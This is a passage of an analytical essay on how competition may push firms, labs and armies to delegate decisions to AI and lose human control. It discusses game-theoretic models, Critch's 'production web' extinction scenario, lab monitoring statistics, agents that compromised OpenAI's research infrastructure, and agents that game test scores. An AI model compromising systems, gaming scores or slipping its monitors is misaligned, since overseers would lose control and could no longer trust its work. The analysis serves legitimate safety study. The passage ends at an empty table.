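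Even the remaining pull depends on the assumption that mistakes cost nothing extra once both firms make them. That could be true of lost business, since dissatisfied policyholders would have nowhere better to go, but not of court-ordered damages. If mistakes cost each insurer 1.5 in either case, two careless insurers earn 0.5 each, while one that keeps review against a careless rival earns 1, so keeping review becomes the dominant strategy. The pull survives only if mistakes cost each firm less than 1 when both make them.

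With more firms, fear of careless rivals can spread. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, draws on Thomas Schelling's work on thresholds, in which each person joins in once enough others have. Suppose one of ten insurers drops review whatever the others do, a second follows once one has, a third once two have, and so on, until all ten have dropped it. If the second insurer had waited for two others, only the first would have dropped it, so two industries with nearly identical attitudes could end up with opposite practices. Hila argues that people can lock a society into lower shared standards of knowledge by delegating without checking, even when each person's choice is sensible, and that communication and institutional norms can prevent this.

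There is some evidence that people behave as the theory assumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. But they were playing a simplified game, and an executive who could be sued may be more careful.

Better AI can turn the safer game back into a dilemma. Once mistakes cost an insurer less than 1, an insurer that is alone in dropping review again earns more than 3. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) concludes that human review is most valuable when a system is almost good enough, so review becomes less valuable as the system improves further. Careful review can also become more expensive. Suppose checking an item properly takes a reviewer a dollar's worth of effort and always catches a mistake,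 but the employer can only pay a bonus for correct final answers. If the AI is wrong on one item in ten, checking changes the result one time in ten, so the bonus has to be at least $10 an item. If the AI is wrong on one item in a thousand, the bonus has to be at least $1,000. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a general version of this result and looks for payment schemes that avoid it. Planted errors, like the fake weapons at airports, might help too.

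*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the same divergence across the economy. The cost of automating a task falls quickly, while the cost of verifying the result rises because feedback is slow and experts are scarce. Firms therefore deploy systems without checking them, and hidden risks build up. Because failures are rare, people also have little reason to maintain skills that don't depend on AI. According to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), natural selection may then leave humans less independent than effective control requires.

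Some delegation would happen even without rivals. In the model of jagged intelligence, a worker who decides whether to use AI saves effort by using it, and so delegates some tasks that the employer would rather leave to people. A monopoly or a government office could also lose control this way, and reducing competition would not prevent it.

### Penalties and retaliation

In the original game, a penalty larger than 1 for dropping review removes the dilemma. Dropping review then earns less than 3 against a careful rival and less than 1 against a careless one, so keeping it is the dominant strategy. The penalty a firm expects must exceed 1, so if inspectors catch one offender in five, the fine has to be more than 5. Courts, regulators and professional bodies could impose such a penalty, though it has to grow with the advantage AI offers.

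The insurers might also restrain each other if they meet year after year. Suppose each keeps review until the other drops it, and then drops it forever. An insurer that drops review first gains 1 this year, earning 4 instead of 3, and loses 1 in every later year, earning 2 instead of 3. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit next year. The later losses are then worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ) today. They are at least as large as the gain of 1 when δ is at least one half, so an insurer that values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's will keep review.

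Most firms care about next year more than that, which helps sustain the threat, but the discount factor also has to include the chance that the rivalry continues. A firm that sees an even chance of new technology overturning its whole market within a year has a discount factor below one half, however patient its shareholders are. A larger prize also raises the discount factor needed to sustain the threat. If the first insurer to drop review could capture most of the market and earn 10 for a year, the discount factor would have to be at least seven eighths.

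The rival must also be able to see the defection. If the rival takes two years to find out, the cheat gains for two years before losing anything, and the discount factor has to be at least 0.71. With a five-year delay, it has to be at least 0.87. If defection is never visible, no degree of patience is enough. An insurer can see its competitor's prices, but it can't easily see whether the competitor's reviewers still read the files. The threat is also flawed from the public's point of view, because carrying it out means that neither insurer reviews anything. A price war would be a better punishment because it could leave the reviewers in place.

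*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a richer version of this problem, in which two AI developers choose how fast to advance. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and whenever the leading developer is ahead of it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the equilibrium. If it is intermediate, racing and mutual restraint are both possible, and if it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. Restraint is harder to sustain when developers can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because one that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

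The firms in that model hold back because the disaster would hurt them. A gradual loss of human control need not end anyone's profits, and could raise them for decades. So even if it eventually did enormous harm to humanity, it would resemble the low-risk case, in which firms keep racing. Firms may have more reason to keep human review when they can see a risk of explosions or lawsuits than when a much larger danger never affects their profits.

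### Competition with many firms

The most detailed recent model of competitive automation is about jobs. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) consider an industry of N identical firms that can replace workers with AI. Each task a firm automates saves it s, but the workers who lose their wages buy less, which costs the industry ℓ in sales. Competition spreads this loss evenly over all N firms, so the firm that automates gets the whole saving and bears only ℓ/N of the loss.

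The firm also faces an integration cost, k, which makes each further task harder to automate. It chooses to automate a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, whereas a share of (s − ℓ)/k would maximize the industry's combined profit. Suppose the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3 per task, so s is 0.7. If workers spend half their income on the industry's products and recover 30 percent of lost wages elsewhere, ℓ is 0.35. With k equal to 1, a monopolist automates 35 percent of tasks, two competitors automate 52.5 percent each, and seven competitors automate 65 percent each. All seven firms earn less than they would at 35 percent, and their workers are also worse off.

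Seven firms that fully understood this would still do it, because each firm's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that an agreement would help, because every firm would gain by breaking it, rivals can't observe a firm's internal automation, and retaliation can't undo layoffs that are largely irreversible. A tax of 0.30 per automated task would bring the seven firms back to 35 percent, and a tax authority can inspect payrolls, which competitors can't do. Profit taxes and a universal basic income wouldn't change the incentive, since neither alters what a firm gains from automating one more task.

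This supports the idea that competition can push firms past the point where they would all like to stop. It gives less support to the claim that firms must copy their rivals to survive. In the basic model, a firm automates to save money and would do so even if its competitors didn't. The pressure to keep up appears only in an extension where an AI also produces more per task than a person. Each firm then hopes to take market share from the others, but the gains cancel out because they all try it. Better AI also widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them as a group. The model doesn't cover control, and a firm could automate 65 percent of its tasks while keeping effective control of all of them.

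Models of races to develop AI suggest that the number of competitors matters in a similar way. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe, and that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed. Breaking up a dominant company might therefore make power less concentrated but increase the pressure to delegate decisions to AI.

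### When the firms gain and others pay

Delegation can also benefit every firm while harming other people. Suppose the two insurers still earn 3 each if both keep review, but AI now saves so much that they earn 4 each if both drop it. An insurer that drops review alone earns 5, and one that keeps it alone earns 2. Each insurer still earns more by dropping review, whatever the other does. But unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, both prefer the result, so they wouldn't want an agreement to keep review. Once nobody reviews claims, nobody trains new claims experts. Twenty years later, policyholders and courts can't find anyone able to judge whether a settlement is fair. If their loss is equivalent to 3, society as a whole gets 5, compared with 6 if both insurers had kept review.

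Retaliation doesn't work here, because each insurer would like the other to drop review. If the two made an agreement, it would be to delegate. A penalty can still work, but it has to exceed 2 and come from someone who represents the people who bear the losses. Those people may be too scattered to organize, or may not have been born yet. A firm also can't lose more than it owns, so a court that held it liable couldn't make it pay in full for a large enough disaster.

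Outsiders should be able to tell the two cases apart, because executives in a prisoner's dilemma have a reason to ask for common rules, while executives who profit at other people's expense have a reason to lobby against them. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and that Altman and other heads of AI companies soon voiced support. We would expect this if the developers see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, although critics suspect that such rules would mainly protect incumbents. Firms that only use AI to make decisions may not regret competing in the same way.

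### The ascended economy and the production web

In both versions of the game, one industry gives up one kind of review. In *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 post on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagined the process continuing through an entire economy. His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company then raises its profits by replacing the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program that runs the business. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Eventually the batteries go into trucks that carry materials between other automated companies, and the economy keeps growing without serving any human purpose.

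Alexander doubted that this could happen on purpose. The first companies sell to people and the next ones sell to those companies, so every chain of demand should end with a human customer. Every chain of ownership should likewise end with a human shareholder. A closed loop, such as a steel company and a mining-robot maker that trade only with each other, would have to form by accident. Alternatively, a hundred layers of companies might separate a mine from any consumer, each slightly misaligned with the one it serves, so that the hundredth was badly misaligned. Alexander also expected superintelligence to arrive before such an economy had time to develop.

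The AI researcher Andrew Critch developed the idea further in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which tells a story about a "production web" that begins with management software. The software recommends profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, including settling quarrels among staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate faster than people can, and those in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other. Manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything join them, and the group no longer needs anything from outside companies. One member then produces software that can do engineering work, including improving the management software. Within a few years machines have replaced nearly all the workers, who leave with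 generous retirement packages.

Up to this point most people in the story are better off, since goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies' real objectives only loosely amount to maximizing production, and they lie in opaque networks that developers trained early in the boom. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which deprives regulators of a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or appeasing it. Nobody can bring a successful lawsuit, because the legal test is harm to consumers and consumers are doing well. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies' facilities, which are also well defended. The companies gradually use up the land, water and oxygen that people need and machines don't, and humanity dies out.

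In Critch's second version of the story, software engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, the banks automate themselves and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, until stricter countries relax their rules or become less important. In a fourth, automated organizations that broker deals online bring about the same result within about two years. Critch says these versions share a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends toward the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up.

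Competition keeps the production web moving toward the same outcome in a similar way. If one company slows down to consult people, a faster one takes its business. Persuading or shutting down a single company therefore changes little, and changing the conditions under which they all compete may be easier. Many different sequences of events could lead to the same outcome, so such scenarios shouldn't be dismissed just because every detail is unlikely. Still, the story is not evidence that any of this will happen, and it assumes that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. One reader objected that large organizations can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel.

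### Would an aligned company turn on its owners?

A more basic objection came up in the discussion that followed. Suppose each company's AI system does what its shareholders want. The company will still automate completely, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it can, but it will use the proceeds as its shareholders wish. If food or oxygen becomes scarce, it will work hard to secure them because its owners need them. An aligned chief executive would also explain to the board where things were heading. On this view, ordinary misalignment causes the catastrophe in the story, and competition only explains why people gave misaligned systems so much freedom.

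The same critic thought that looking after people would be too cheap to seriously disadvantage a company. If everyone else reinvests 99 percent of their income and one group reinvests 95 percent, the critic estimated that the group's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. If growth is proportional to the share reinvested, the loss is only about a third. Competition of this kind would take a very long time to eliminate a group that spends a little of its income on looking after people.

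Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition reduces it. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is still doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to hold fewer. The system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board makes the same concession and wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because antitrust law limits deals between competitors. The system obeys at each step, but small departures from the board's wishes can still compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

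The critic replied that a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while moving away from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment. This is partly a disagreement about what "misalignment" means. The substantive question is how much human supervision it takes to keep a system aligned while it acts quickly. If a few days of attention a year are enough, almost any company can provide them. If supervision must be constant, the board is in the same position as the insurers, and the original game applies.

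The objection makes extinction look much less likely in a world of well-aligned companies, but it gives less reason to expect that humans will keep control. Shareholders may receive excellent dividends and still lose effective control of their company, and people who own no shares have no claim on the company's loyalty. A system that faithfully serves its owners will also harm outsiders if the owners want it to and the law allows it. Critch quotes Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who describes this outcome as "Bob has a great business, AI gets the future", meaning that Bob and the AI both benefit from their arrangement while everyone else loses.

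In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models companies that delegate computing capacity to imperfectly aligned AI agents. The agents care partly about profit and partly about a score that is worthless to the owners, such as one earned by passing a test without doing the work. The owners know this but can't control how the agents use the capacity. Market prices partly restrain the agents. If agents everywhere divert capacity from useful work, companies need fewer workers, wages fall, and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable, which gives agents that care about profit more reason to return to it.

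Shared danger weakens this restraint. In the model, diversion raises the risk of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output but leaves the agents' scores intact. As the risk grows, useful work becomes less attractive to the agents, so they divert more and raise the risk further. An economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Each investor in AI ignores its own contribution to the overall risk, so companies may install too much AI, although Pinter also constructs a two-sector economy in which one sector has too little. When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, their central estimates implied little diversion and a single stable outcome, but those estimates are guesses. The restraint also works only on agents that care about profit.

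Competition could also benefit people directly. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) shows that humans can get a larger share of what they and AIs produce together when several AIs compete to work with them. This only works if people still have something to offer and the AIs bargain separately, which copies of a single model might not do.

### What must be true in a sector

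For rivalry to push a sector toward loss of control, all of the following must hold:

- Unreviewed AI decisions leave a firm better off than reviewed ones, after it has paid for whatever mistakes customers and courts make it pay for. Where a single error can ruin the firm, this may never be true.
- Review costs enough, in money or time, to affect how the firm competes. If a firm can check a sample of decisions overnight without delaying anyone, it has little reason to stop.
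- Customers, lenders or investors will move to a faster or cheaper rival. Patients who insist on seeing a doctor take away much of the advantage of a clinic without one.
- The penalty that a firm expects for dropping review is smaller than what it gains. This depends on the chance of detection as well as the size of the fine.
- The firms either can't sustain an agreement to keep review or don't want one. They can't if defection is hard to see, if there are too many of them, if the rivalry may soon end or if the law forbids the agreement. They don't want one if outsiders or later generations bear the cost.
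- The firm loses effective control of its decisions when it stops reviewing them, for instance because the staff who could take them back have left.
- The AI systems serve their owners imperfectly, or serve them well at the expense of people who have no say. If neither is true, owners could use the same systems to preserve human control, and would do so if they valued it enough to pay for it.

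## How far companies and individuals have handed decisions to AI

Outsiders can rarely check these conditions, because few firms publish how they review their AI systems or what the systems' mistakes cost them. Companies that build AI have begun to publish figures on how much they and their customers delegate to it, but most of these figures measure how much work AI does, which is a poor guide to who makes the decisions.

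A programmer who asks an AI agent to add a payment page to a website hands over a lot of work and a few decisions, such as which files to change, but still decides whether the site should charge for anything. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures this split in its coding agent, Claude Code. The study used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only 20 percent of the execution decisions (which files to edit, which commands to run).

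These percentages give every decision equal weight, so the choice of a programming language can count as much as the choice of a product. They also exclude sessions that run without a person taking turns. Anthropic says such sessions make up a substantial share of use, and people presumably decide least in them.

The people who delegated the most work were also the best equipped to judge it. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction from users whom the model rated experts at the task, compared with five for novices. Users rated intermediate or better also achieved verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, about twice as often as novices. So far, then, delegating execution hasn't required people to give up the knowledge they need for effective control. But most of these users presumably learned their trade before agents could do it, and seven months of sessions is too short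 a period to show whether their successors will learn it too.

### Inside the AI developers

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Infobae's article on the filing, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, says each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Among other reports that cite Anthropic, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Claude's share at 80 percent, and The Decoder puts it at over 90 percent.

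Engineers at Anthropic increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it. They can't be reading every line as they once did, because an engineer who spent an hour a day on review in 2024 would now need 45 hours a day to review the larger volume of code as carefully.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, posted in September 2026, introduced an index that estimates how much of the company's research is led by AI. The index uses a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, AI at level 3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where Anthropic says AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find a problem, work out a solution, and test and deploy it with nobody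 involved. Anthropic estimated that 26 percent of its AI research and development was at level 4 in August, up from under 1 percent in February, and that none was at level 5.

Anthropic got these figures by having its own models rate the company's work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists problems that Anthropic acknowledges, including the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate work that AI produced. The records may also be incomplete. For example, someone might post that Claude fixed a bug overnight without mentioning that an engineer spent the afternoon working out what was wrong.

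Supervision at this scale is mostly automated. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring program checks every action before an agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second program reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. People could still have effective control if the programs pick the right 50, but we can't tell from the counts alone whether they do.

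METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to an outside check. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other AI developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Competition therefore limits what the public can learn about how much companies delegate to AI.

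OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finish, without help, the tasks that researchers give them. It puts the October rate at 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and at 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13 percent. An earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), explains that until then an AI agent had judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI had dropped the tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

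Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If they stopped assigning jobs that agents tend to fail, the success rate would go up even if the agents stayed the same. The rate also varies widely by job, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 58 percent for analysis and 25 percent for writing the software that serves models to users.

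Somebody else chose all of these tasks. In September, OpenAI said that people still set research priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, and that very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. People may not keep this role for long. The researchers who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. Some of them said they developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, by talking with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Infobae also mentions a researcher who had no confidence that people would stay ahead in generating ideas for much longer.

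Anthropic has tested Claude on a smaller kind of planning decision, choosing the next step at a difficult point in a real research session. Claude's score against the human researcher rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. The Next Web describes the score both as picking a better step than the researcher and as matching the researcher's judgment, so it is unclear which one the score measures. Either way, the test measures Claude's ability and doesn't show how far researchers let it make these decisions.

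It is hard to tell whether competition caused any of this delegation. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. A laboratory would adopt such a useful tool even if it had no rivals, and one that had rivals would fall far behind without it, so convenience and competition could each explain the delegation. Anthropic comes closest to naming competition as a cause, since it expects its figures to change if developers coordinated on the pace of progress. But that remark also covers its figures on monitoring and computing power, so it doesn't show how coordination would affect delegation in particular.

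OpenAI has shown that it can still stop its systems. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on Astra again, and other models took up about 85 percent of the computing power this freed. Stopping one model is much easier than doing the research without agents. The researchers' answers suggest that losing agents would feel like losing a large part of the staff. Some of the human help that could replace agents is already declining. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments, but attendance has dropped and one team has stopped holding them, though for now restarting them would take little more than an announcement.

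### Approving and interrupting

Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action unless the user told it not to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, tracks how people changed this as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, they did so over 40 percent of the time. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work that the agent does before it stops.)

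Anthropic takes this to mean that people stop approving each step and watch for problems instead. That is plausible, since someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt. But not every interruption is oversight. In a sample of interruptions, 32 percent supplied missing context or corrections, while 17 percent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. It is also impossible to tell from the study whether users who didn't interrupt were watching.

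The comparison may also be weaker evidence about the effect of experience than it seems. It covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start.

Another result counts against the idea that competition already forces people to delegate as much as they can. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1 percent) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth even when better models came out. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. Users therefore hadn't yet felt enough pressure, or enough trust, to delegate as much as they could.

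Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a later change that made auto mode, which dispenses with step-by-step approval, the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. The change affects even people who never thought about the matter. Anthropic reports that users had approved 97 percent of permission requests, and that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. Most of the requests were probably harmless, but a person who approves nearly all of them may have little more than nominal control even under manual review.

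Among business customers that adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25 percent more code changes. A manager who saw a rival gain that much would be tempted to delegate too, as in the insurers' game. However, the customers chose whether to adopt it, and those that did may already have been more productive. Users can easily take this decision back by setting a different default, but they first have to notice that the supplier made it for them.

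### What other firms let agents do

Many companies build their own agents on Anthropic's models, and the study of autonomy includes a sample of nearly a million actions by such agents. Anthropic had Claude classify each action. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them, and only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, as when an agent emails a customer. People had some part in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on the most complex, where approving every step is least practical.

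The 0.8 percent is less reassuring for an agent that takes many actions in a row. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a run of 100 actions would have about a 55 percent chance of including at least one. For control, it also matters more whether a company can stop using its agent than whether it can undo single actions. A company might be able to undo everything its agent has done and still be unable to operate without it.

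Anthropic could see only individual actions, and it couldn't always tell whether they were real. For example, the sample includes agents that trade cryptocurrency with little supervision, but the trades may have been simulated. Some firms may also have people check the results later, which Anthropic wouldn't see. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

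Broader counts of delegation mostly measure tasks rather than decisions. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that nearly eight in ten business interactions with Claude were automated. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes research on roughly 250,000 conversations, in more than half of which people delegated consequential tasks. Someone who delegates a consequential task, such as drafting a contract, may still negotiate every clause.

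None of these figures measures how often an agent makes the final decision on a loan, a job application, a large purchase or a promotion. Lenders and employers would have to publish the override rates and decision times that Boudreaux suggests watching. The figures also don't show why firms delegated. A bank that automated lending to save on salaries would look the same in Anthropic's data as one that did it because a competitor approved loans in minutes. This is a serious gap in the evidence for the reply to muddling through, because lending, hiring and management are where competitive delegation would affect the most people who had no say in it.

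### How quickly agents became able to do more

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which had been released two months earlier.

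Epoch AI has tried to automate its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models averaged 65 percent by the standards Epoch applies to people. In a smaller trial the previous February, AI had failed every task one researcher tried to hand over. That researcher had forecast only that this would change by the end of the decade. The two results aren't directly comparable, since a model can average 65 percent without fully completing most of the tasks.

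These scores give a rough upper limit on how much work people could sensibly delegate, and that limit rose quickly. A firm that tried agents in the autumn of 2025 and rejected them would have had good reason to reconsider within a year. Surveys of what firms delegate, including the autonomy study from February, therefore go out of date fast.

These results don't show that anyone gave up decisions. In a freelance project, the client decides what to commission and whether to accept the result. The client also has to check the work closely, because with a success rate of 41 percent, most of it still falls short of a professional's.

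### Delegation in private life

The largest study of delegation by individuals is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026). It analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 to examine how talking to AI might lead people away from their own judgment. The paper defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because a transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

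The researchers looked for three kinds of potential for disempowerment. An AI might distort a user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion about government surveillance. A user might let the AI make moral judgments, such as whether a partner is abusive. Or a user might hand over personal decisions, for example by asking what to text a date and sending the answer word for word. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential.

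Severe cases were rare. The potential to distort reality was severe in 0.076 percent of conversations, and each of the other two kinds was severe in between 0.01 and 0.076 percent. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those on software. In 0.018 percent of all conversations, the person seemed to have actually acted against their own values on the AI's advice. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, since people who regret such a message may never come back to say so.

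These figures are less exact than their decimals suggest. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 percent of the AI's ratings fell within one level of a human rater's. But on a four-level scale, a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Because severe cases are so rare, even a few false alarms per 10,000 conversations would greatly inflate their measured rate. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

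The study also looked at each conversation in isolation, so it can't show whether someone who consults Claude every day could still manage without it. And its definition of disempowerment leaves out much of what matters for control. A person who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but has a satellite receiver doesn't count as disempowered, because they don't need that skill to act on their values. That is sensible for one traveller, but the low rates aren't evidence that people in general remain able to take decisions back.

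Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common, especially from the middle of 2025. People may have started to trust AI more, or the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed, and the data aren't enough to separate these explanations.

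Competition doesn't force people to ask Claude about a breakup. They seem to have delegated these decisions because it was convenient or comforting, or because they were in distress. But competition could affect the companies that supply the advice. Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation, so a company that trained its models to win approval might encourage dependence. Sharma and colleagues tested the kind of model developers use to predict which answers people will prefer. Using it to select answers didn't change the rate of disempowering ones much, so pressure to win approval hadn't clearly shaped the training signal they examined.

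### Agents that buy and send

Newer personal agents can send the messages they draft. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and on December 2 opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, using any accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that over 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's rival agent, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

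The companies are competing with each other, but their customers mostly aren't. Someone who lets an agent reorder groceries does it to save time, and would lose little by going back to shopping themselves. This could change when people want the same scarce thing. If other people's agents can book an apartment viewing within seconds of the listing, a person who insists on approving each message may never get to see the apartment.

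A user can disconnect an agent in a moment and return most of what it bought, but can't unsend an email to an employer. We can't tell from the number of accounts how many users let the agent buy things or send emails without asking first.

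## Delegation in armed forces and governments

Armed forces could have stronger reasons to delegate than any firm or shopper. An army that loses a battle because its officers decided too slowly may not get a second chance, whereas someone who loses an apartment to another person's AI agent can look for a different one. States also write the rules that might restrain delegation, and no higher authority can make them comply.

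### Why rivalry between states may push harder

A large enough fine would have kept the two insurers from dropping review, but no authority can fine a great power. States can only bind themselves by agreement. Their main forum for autonomous weapons, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any member can block a new rule, including the countries it would restrain most. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules at the convention's conference in November 2026, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

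Speed also matters more in war than in insurance. A slow insurer loses customers over months, so it has time to notice and copy its rival. A ship's crew may have seconds to shoot down a missile, and if a person needs longer than that to approve the shot, the missile hits. The threat of retaliation could restrain insurers, but it is weaker when an advantage decides a war, because the defeated state may be unable to retaliate.

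States would struggle to check on each other, too. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare AI with nuclear missiles. A Cold War treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not another that looked the same from outside, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons. No instrument can do this for a drone's software. A drone that waits for an operator's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner could switch its mode after the inspectors leave.

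American military planners cite their rivals as a reason to delegate. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. Its drafters wrote that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This is a much more direct appeal to competition than anything in Anthropic's or OpenAI's figures on their own delegation. But armed forces also cite rivals when they want money, so the sentence is better evidence of which arguments persuade people inside the Pentagon than of what the Pentagon would do without a rival.

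The pressure is also less constant than in business. A firm learns every quarter whether it is losing customers, but an army at peace can keep slow procedures for decades because nothing tests them. In peacetime each side acts on what it believes about the other, as the insurers did when mistakes were expensive. States that can't inspect each other's software have little to reassure them. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House asserted that competitors already use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

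### Four levels of military delegation

An army can delegate some of the decisions that lead to a strike and keep others, so it helps to separate four levels.

| Level | The decision | An example of delegating it |
|---|---|---|
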